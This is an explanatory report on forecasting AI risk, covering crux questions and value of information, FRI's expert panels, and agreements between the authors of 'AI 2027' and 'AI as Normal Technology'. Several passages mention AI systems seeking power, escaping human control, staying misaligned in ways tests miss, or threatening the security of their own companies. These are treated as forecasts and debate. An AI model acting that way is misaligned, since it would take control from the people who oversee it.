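Among the questions for 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would put the risk at 1% if superforecasters as a group came to put it at 5% or more. The median concerned participant would drop to 6% if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, halved their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the researchers would keep their own estimates the same whether or not the researchers halved theirs.

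If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were reasoning this way rather than simply deferring to their peers. That is sensible, but these questions are less useful than their scores suggest, because they don't identify the evidence. The answers are also circular to some extent, because most of the skeptics were superforecasters themselves and were predicting their response to a change in their own group's views.

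The question about alignment researchers was also the strongest divergent crux. Its median pair was Riley, who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, who put it at one in a billion. Riley gave a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire gave a 1% chance and would keep the same estimate either way. Their combined probability of the halving is 4.8%, so the likely result is that the researchers stay worried, Riley becomes more worried, and the disagreement grows by 10.33%.

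The arithmetic is the same as for Blake and Yael, but with good news in place of bad. The skeptics thought it less likely than the concerned group did that evaluators would find dangerous abilities, that the government would adopt AI policies, or that alignment researchers would relax. The concerned group should move towards the skeptics if the alarming events do not happen, but away from them if the reassuring events do not happen. The sign of the VOD therefore depends heavily on whether the event would be good or bad news, and one side can still have good reason to watch a divergent crux.

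### Red flags

People often use "crux" for any event that would change their minds dramatically, however unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag if it would make someone much more worried and a green flag if much less. An event like this counts for little in VOI when people think it will probably never happen.

One red flag for the skeptics was a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and be at least ten times as bad by either measure. The disasters would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median skeptic gave them only about a 0.2% chance. Someone with those numbers would expect to gain about 0.5% of the maximum information from finding out whether the disasters happened. The same person would expect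 to learn more than twice as much from a question about an event that had a 20% chance of happening and would only double their estimate.

For the concerned group, a long war between major powers was a red flag with a high VOI, because the median participant gave it an 11.5% chance and would raise their estimate of AI risk to 40% if it happened. The group's green flags included a solution to the alignment problem and, less obviously, a language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed. The question also required sound theoretical reasons to believe the model was reliable, and several participants thought this would show that people understood such models much better. If the question resolved positively, the median estimate would fall to 8%.

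The skeptics' green flags were signs that AI development had slowed, such as a collapse in investment, which would halve the median estimate to 0.05%. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, so a delay would mainly reassure them about the years before 2100.

VOI is more useful for choosing which questions to study, while red flags are more useful for deciding what should set off an alarm. The distinction also matters when one side thinks the other has misjudged the odds. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each event, the median for the question about dangerous abilities rose about 120-fold. The skeptics expect to learn almost nothing from the evaluators, but they should expect to learn much more if the concerned group is right about how likely a yes is.

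### How firm the scores are

With only 11 people in each group, some of the rankings are largely luck. To test them, Rosenberg and colleagues drew many random groups of 11 from their participants, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. The skeptics' top question beat each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but their ranking below the top few was mostly noise.

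One question that participants answered twice shows how unreliable the ten-minute forecasts can be. In the ten-minute version of the question about escalating disasters, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would have risen to 37% if the disasters happened. In the hour-long version, the figure was 17%, which was lower than the group's median estimate without any disasters, so the same event now suggested lower risk. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

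The researchers also calculated what each person's estimate would be if an event did not happen, instead of asking for it. This magnifies small errors when the event is likely. Suppose someone's overall estimate is 20%, and they give an event an 80% chance and say that it would raise their estimate to 22%. Their estimate if the event does not happen must be 12%. If they had said 23%, that figure would be 8%. People also revised their overall estimates during the study, so the same person's starting estimate can differ between questions.

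Most participants seem to have answered by imagining what else would probably be true if the event had happened. A strict new law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also suggest that something had frightened the government into acting. Their answers therefore don't show whether they thought the law would help.

Nobody had applied these measures to forecasts about AI before, so no earlier result showed whether 5% is good or bad for a single question. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, later used VOI to score questions drawn from interviews with experts. How far several answers together would close the gap is also unclear, because the earlier study asked about one event at a time and the events are plainly related. The median concerned participant's forecast would fall to about 23% if evaluators found no dangerous abilities by 2030, and rise to about 32% if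 the alignment researchers had not become less worried. Both could easily be true in 2030, but the study didn't ask participants what they would forecast in that case.

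## Questions chosen by method and by larger panels, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, the skeptics and the concerned group looked for cruxes by arguing for two months. The Forecasting Research Institute has also interviewed experts individually about what would change their minds, and put the same questions to hundreds of people in a monthly survey.

### Interviewing for cruxes

A conditional tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions arranged by date and ending in the event people care about. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues built trees whose final event was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Thirteen of the experts put the risk above 10%, and one put it below 1%.

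Each interview began with the person's current estimate. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. The person picked the best one, or combined several, and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They then looked for a further event by 2050, and another by 2070, each time assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The 10% floor was meant to rule out remote disasters, but people still tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events.

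The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters, all skeptics from the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each, and their answers helped the researchers choose a shortlist. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 concerned experts answered a few each. McCaslin and colleagues scored the questions by value of information (VOI), expressed as a percentage of the most each person could learn.

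The table shows the average scores, and the average factor by which a person's risk estimate would change if the event happened.

| Event | Superforecasters' score / change in risk | Experts' score / change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the world's response does not reduce the danger | 6.34% / ×23 | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% / ×13 | 1.26% / ×1.9 |
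| By 2050, developers try to shut down a costly AI because it sought power | 1.59% / ×2.4 | 3.00% / ×1.4 |
| By 2030, specialists agree that cheap extinction-level pathogens are coming | 1.37% / ×1.9 | 0.18% / ×0.8 |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% / ×1.3 | 10.19% / ×4.2 |
| In 2070, no AI is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.37% / ×0.8 | 14.71% / ×1.5 |

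The question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life ranked first among the 2030 questions for both groups, but it may not be a shared crux, because one superforecaster produced most of the skeptics' score. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%, so this scenario accounted for half of the extinction risk they saw. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this person and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven.

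Two of the events would move the groups in opposite directions. If no capable and aligned AI exists in 2070, the experts would on average become more worried and the superforecasters less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters would infer that nobody had built very capable AI at all. The other event is an agreement among specialists about pathogens.

The experts expected to learn far more from the later questions. Questions for 2040 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for 2030, one of the few statistically significant differences in the study. If the experts are right, the 2030 answers will provide only a small part of the evidence that matters. The superforecasters rated the two periods about equally.

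McCaslin and colleagues also asked seven of the superforecasters about every combination of the first four events in the table. Their average risk estimate was 0.94%. It would fall to about 0.3% if none of the four happened and rise to about 10% if all four did. Even after all four events, one of which involves a million deaths, the superforecasters' average would still be lower than the experts' existing estimate of 17%.

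By then, two of the superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, though none of the questions had resolved. McCaslin and colleagues think either the events of those months or the exercise itself may have caused the increases.

### Better than popular questions

To test whether the interviews had produced more informative questions, McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters to score ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by about 2030, those from the interviews averaged 1.2% of the maximum score, nine times the average of a little over 0.1% for the popular questions. Excluding the one extreme answer lowers the ratio to about six. The highest-scoring popular question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems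 of aligning superintelligence. Questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored zero.

The comparison somewhat favors the interviews, because the researchers chose several of the shortlisted questions based on quick ratings from the same superforecasters. They chose the forecasting sites' questions for popularity, and those sites don't try to maximize VOI. Still, the experts raised subjects that the sites had neglected. Harm caused by AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions and 7% of those on the sites. Existing questions on the sites mostly or fully covered only two of the 31 ideas about alignment from the interviews.

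The researchers were much worse at guessing which questions would matter to the experts. They asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to rank the questions in advance. As a check, they also included one drawn at random from the low-ranked questions, about AI buying goods on its own. It came second among the experts' 2030 questions. Only four to six experts answered each question, so this could be luck, but it suggests that people who understand a worldview may still not know what would change it.

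### A monthly panel

A large panel might reveal disagreements that a study of two dozen people would miss. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025, published its first results that November and is due to run for three years. According to the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and their explanations in the first three surveys, or waves, totaled 1.7 million words.

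Experts from different professions made similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of the forecasts about AI progress, and expected less progress on 26%. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71%.

One of the clearer disagreements was about driverless cars, which made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert forecast that this share would be 20% at the end of 2030, compared with 12% for the median member of the public and 8% for the median superforecaster. Experts also expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts only about drug discovery.

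Forecasts differed more within the expert group than between professions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. When people are this unsure, many outcomes will seem plausible both to a forecaster who expects fast progress and to one who expects slow progress.

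Experts' forecasts about mathematics varied widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The most confident quarter gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. If AI does this by 2040, the result will favor a forecast of 81% over one of 30% by a likelihood ratio of 2.7, or 1.4 bits. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems, by the end of 2030.

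But these comparisons sort people by profession or by how fast they expect AI to progress, rather than by how dangerous they think it is. The institute plans to look for "schools of thought", groups of panelists who answer many questions alike. That might show whether the panel's optimists and pessimists differ about 2030.

### How far the groups moved

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first wave, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The table combines those answers with two others reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

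| Group | Average impact by 2040, as forecast in 2025 | Same forecast in 2026 | Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Share who expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 2037 | 42.0% |

All three groups' forecasts rose. The superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as the experts did, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's forecast hardly changed, so its distance from the superforecasters' forecast doubled. Among individual participants, about 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level, while 11% lowered theirs by as much.

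The superforecasters also no longer expect powerful AI to arrive later than the experts do. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected "advanced AI" 14 years later than AI experts did. The survey and the tournament used different definitions and different experts, so their dates are not directly comparable.

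Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. The survey asked for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best model's result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

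Groups that expected more progress in AI were not more afraid of it. The public expected the least progress and was also the least likely to think that AI would do good. Superforecasters had raised their forecasts the most and were the most hopeful.

### What counts as rapid progress

The panel's most quoted question described three possible worlds in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Experts estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid world and 28% for the slow one, and the institute first reported these figures as the chances of those worlds occurring.

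The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that the two can differ a great deal. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, so this person's best answer is the expected share:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

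A person who expects the panel to vote almost at random could give the same answer while holding quite different beliefs about AI. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted they had misread the question, and titotal suspected that many others had too.

The institute corrected the wording of its report. Ezra Karger defended the design, saying that researchers can check a forecast of the panel's vote and that such a forecast separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what they think their peers will conclude. He also said the error did not much affect the report's main findings, which rested on many other questions. That is fair, but this question came closest to asking how fast AI would progress overall. As titotal suggested, the institute could have asked for people's own probabilities as well as their forecasts of the vote.

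Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the slow scenario was too demanding. It included household robots that load dishwashers and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours. Bouchard put the chance of this scenario by 2030 below 0.1%, and thought that calling it "slow" would raise people's answers. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. AI agents now often finish software jobs of that length, so at least the programming condition looks much less demanding than Bouchard believed.

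In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment made a similar complaint about another wave. It objected to the institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish" about AI overtaking them, saying this left out the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI overtakes them.

### From progress to catastrophe

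The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, linked the near-term scenarios to views on risk. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and asked how likely AI was to cause one if progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

| AI causes a catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
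|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The new panel's experts think rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given the same event a 12% chance without assuming any particular pace of progress. That is higher than the new panel's figure for rapid progress, perhaps because the tournament attracted more people who already worried about AI.

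These figures allow a rough estimate of how much someone could learn from the pace of progress. Suppose someone accepted both medians for 2100 and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely. Their estimate today would be 6%, and learning which had happened would be worth about 7% of the maximum. Allowing for moderate progress would probably lower that value. So learning how fast AI overall had developed by 2030 would be worth about as much to this person as the best single question was to a typical participant in 2023.

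It might do little to settle the dispute, though. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If rapid progress raised everyone's odds by the same factor, an estimate of 0.1% would rise to about 0.5% and one of 10% to about 38%, but the ratio between the odds would stay the same. Panelists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity.

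Superforecasters and experts largely agreed that smaller disasters were likely. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62% and the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them.

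Rapid progress would also bring larger benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in the following wave, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Rapid progress by 2030 would therefore give optimists and pessimists more reason to believe in both AI's benefits and its dangers.

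### Cruxes that a language model misses

Interviews and surveys take a lot of labor, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might reduce the work of searching for questions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can name the cruxes behind its own forecasts. The researchers had models forecast the same event many times, and defined a crux as a factual question on which those forecasts differed and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

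The study compared three ways of using a model to find cruxes. The model could name them in advance, pick them out of a single finished forecast, or compare many finished forecasts two at a time. The study used nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games and about 30 for each of 15 Metaculus questions. For the basketball games, the model that named cruxes in advance had read the same scouting reports that the forecasts relied on, so missing information cannot explain its mistakes.

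The cruxes that models named in advance matched the real ones less often than they would have if the researchers had mixed the two lists and relabeled the items at random. Before one game, a model suggested that free throws might decide it, but the forecasts differed over matters such as how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game. Reading a single forecast worked better but still missed many cruxes. Five of the nine forecasts for a game revealed only 61% of the cruxes that all nine revealed.

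A conditional-tree interview also asks people to name their cruxes in advance. Humans may be better at this than language models, though the 2023 study gives some reason for doubt. Forecasting basketball is also very different from forecasting human extinction, and variation among one model's forecasts differs from disagreement between two people with different worldviews. But LEAP has already collected a large body of written reasoning from people who disagree. Comparing optimists' and pessimists' explanations in pairs might reveal cruxes that neither person would think to mention in an interview.

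## What the authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree and disagree on

In July 2025, CSET hosted a workshop for people with very different views about AI's future. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Participants included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon escapes human control. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread slowly through society, as electricity did. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who also attended, brought both writing teams together to write down what they agreed on. Asterisk published the result that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

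### A scenario and an essay

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. Each system helps make the next. During 2027 the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which people lose control, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

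The authors chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, but they expected a somewhat longer wait. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top humans at nearly everything was 2028, while Larsen and Eli Lifland both said 2031. The authors also knew that such a detailed story would be wrong in places. In the scenario, AI systems come to want, for their own sake, the things that are useful for almost any goal. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the authors gave that outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

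Twelve days after the scenario appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor and his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They expect the pace of change to depend less on what AI can do than on how quickly people and organizations adopt it. They also expect people to keep plenty of work, including controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

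Kokotajlo's team is much more worried about catastrophe, but neither team gave a probability of one in the joint article.

### What they agree on

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree mostly about the period before "strong AGI". The authors define this as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the shared claims about how AI will develop and what would disprove each one.

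| Shared claim | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology that spreads gradually, and people move to other tasks when it takes over theirs | Mass unemployment or a sudden leap in research speed before then |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology | Only the arrival of strong AGI could test this |
| AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028 | Scores that stall |
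| In 2029, AI may still fail at chores such as booking a flight | Almost nothing, since the claim is only that failure would not be very surprising |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Strong AGI in 2028 or earlier |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs and AI will not independently discover new science | Either of these happening sooner |
| AI will be at least as important as the internet | A long period of disappointing results, though the claim has no date |
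| On the current path, AI systems will stay misaligned, often in ways that tests miss | A reliable method of alignment |

The claim about benchmarks looks right so far, since by late 2026 the best models had largely solved many tests that were hard in 2025. This doesn't favor either team, because both expected it. The claim about new science looks doubtful, because by late 2026, more than two years before the date in question, AI had already settled several well-known open problems in mathematics. However, mathematics may not count as science, and people can dispute whether AI solved the problems "independently".

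Some of the agreement leaves room for forecasts different enough to bet on. The authors wrote that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Someone could honestly say that whether they gave the outcome a 25% chance or a 75% chance. If it happened, the result would favor the 75% forecast over the 25% forecast by three to one, or 1.6 bits.

The teams probably do differ here. Kokotajlo's team thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected it to take much longer. Neither team gave percentages, so we can't tell from the joint article how far apart they were.

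The remaining agreements are about policy rather than predictions. Both teams want more alignment research, and both want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems from controlling nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions on their own. They support independent audits, whistleblower protections, and governments with enough expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. They think AI's spread through the economy is generally good. They also agree that very rapid AI improvement in secret inside one company would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it.

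### What they still dispute

The deepest disagreement is over where strong AGI would come from. Kokotajlo's team sees today's systems as its forerunners and expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger. They think general ability depends on both a system and its surroundings, so a system would have to acquire it through use in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress.

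The two teams interpret test scores differently. Kapoor and Narayanan think a model could outscore every human at fixing sample software bugs without being ready to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's team agrees that scores overstate a model's usefulness, but thinks they do so by less. It treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close automation is.

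They also disagree about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan see alignment as helpful but rely heavily on other ways of controlling AI. Kokotajlo's team thinks those methods will work for weaker systems but fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, making alignment essential. Forecasts about progress or adoption don't test this disagreement directly, and both sides expect an AI that is still weak enough to control to behave well.

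Within a few years, there could be evidence on two of the disputes: how much AI speeds up AI research and how quickly it takes over whole jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan have said in advance what would count against them on both, which few people in this debate have done. They wrote in Asterisk that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. They also said they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it builds better versions of itself.

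Narayanan may also have offered an earlier test. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reported that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This report is second-hand, and people could disagree about what counts as "fairly general".

Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept every apparent success as support for their thesis, either. In a heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that readers who moved towards the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. This is consistent, because if adoption sets the pace, a weak model supports their thesis no more than a strong one undermines it. But it also means that model releases, which provide most of the news about AI, can't do much to test the thesis.

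*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, proposes a more concrete threshold: people who expect AGI to be far off should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans supervised the work. Crossing the threshold might not produce agreement, because Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

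### How the scenario's forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo's team works, has graded the scenario twice. For each measurable forecast, the graders compared actual progress with what the scenario had predicted for the same date. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's.

| Forecast in the scenario | What happened |
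|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue at a yearly rate of $18 billion by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion AI company by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
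| China pools its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The last two rows come from the second grading. The graders got 65% by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 forecasts concerned computing power. Averaging the forecasts individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. One grade also depends on which version of a forecast is used. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

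Scores on the bug-fixing test rose 2.5 points from 72%, far less than the 13 points the scenario forecast. Respondents to a survey analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also guessed too high. They expected 88% on this test by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%. They also underestimated the companies' combined revenue by about half. Someone who thinks benchmark scores improve faster than usefulness would have guessed nearly the reverse, though revenue shows only that customers are paying, not that their work has changed.

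An outside assessment by the newsletter Second Thoughts focused on a different weakness. It treated how much AI speeds up AI research, often called uplift, as the most important part of the forecast, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had given themselves only 17% on it. They replied that the figure was misleading because they had graded later progress from their original estimate of uplift in early 2025, which they had since decided was too high.

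As a made-up example, suppose "AI 2027" had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4, and its authors now think it began at 1.05 and has reached 1.25. Uplift has risen by the predicted 0.2, but it is only 0.05 above the old starting point, so the grade is 25%. The revised starting point is a fair defense of the predicted growth rate, but it is also an admission that they misjudged the level of uplift at the time they wrote. Lifland acknowledged that nobody can observe uplift directly.

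In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of that rise may come from dropping the old forecasts for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one they had missed by so much, and for computing power in late 2025. The AI Futures Project said its biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey it used. The scenario had also described the leading company as protected against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The graders thought this description did not fit Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents.

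Even at 70%, the scenario is a good forecast by the standards of its time, and it overestimated progress when most forecasts underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, and AI experts somewhat too little. Those who had expected too much were mostly the heads of AI companies.

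Some of *AI 2027*'s forecasts for the end of 2026 are harder to meet. The scenario implied that AI would by then complete, with 80% reliability, coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's figure in the spring was 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings, or one about every six weeks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated in April that the figure was doubling about every four months.

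The accuracy of *AI 2027* so far is also weak evidence for its later predictions. A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that it contains two stories, one in which things carry on much as usual until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Being right about the first makes the second more likely only if rival accounts got the first one wrong, and Kapoor and Narayanan also expected rapid AI progress on tests while ordinary life continued.

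The newsletter's author first wrote that the opposing views "do not diverge" before strong AGI. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could distinguish between them until then, and the author changed it to "do not diverge much". Lifland expected plenty of evidence, but worried that people would not change their minds unless some of it was obviously conclusive.

### Extending the line

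Lifland and colleagues' August forecast shows how much depends on an assumption that both teams could test. They wanted to know when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. In the simplest version of their method, coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

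log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The current uplift is in dispute. Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4 in an internal survey, while METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downward. With the rest of Kokotajlo's numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 moves the date to about September 2027, and 1.2 moves it to about May 2029. Even 1.04 delays it only until 2030.

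People who disagree widely about how useful coding AI is today should still get dates within three years of each other if they accept that the excess will keep doubling. Kapoor and Narayanan have reason to reject that assumption. They expect the remaining parts of the job to be those that depend on messy, real-world experience, where progress could be much slower. A few more years of data on uplift would test this better than more argument about how large the uplift is now.

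### Two readings of 2026

People have interpreted AI companies' revenue in opposite ways. In the comments on the Second Thoughts assessment, Lifland cited its "insane" growth as a sign that businesses were adopting AI quickly. The newsletter's author, who belongs to neither team, agreed that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together was extraordinary for such a young technology, but considered it very low for systems as capable as their test scores implied. That suggested either that the scores overstated the systems' abilities or that adoption was difficult. Both comparisons are reasonable, and more revenue data won't decide between them until someone says how much revenue to expect under each view.

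On 10 November 2026, both teams published work on AI that does AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, roughly the result of attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74), and calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation would mean a speed-up from AI alone of 1.2 to 2.4 times.

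The speed-up shocked the forecasters themselves. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

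A year earlier, Kokotajlo and Lifland had agreed with their rivals that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. They said they agreed "only barely" because their median forecasts were 2030 and 2035.

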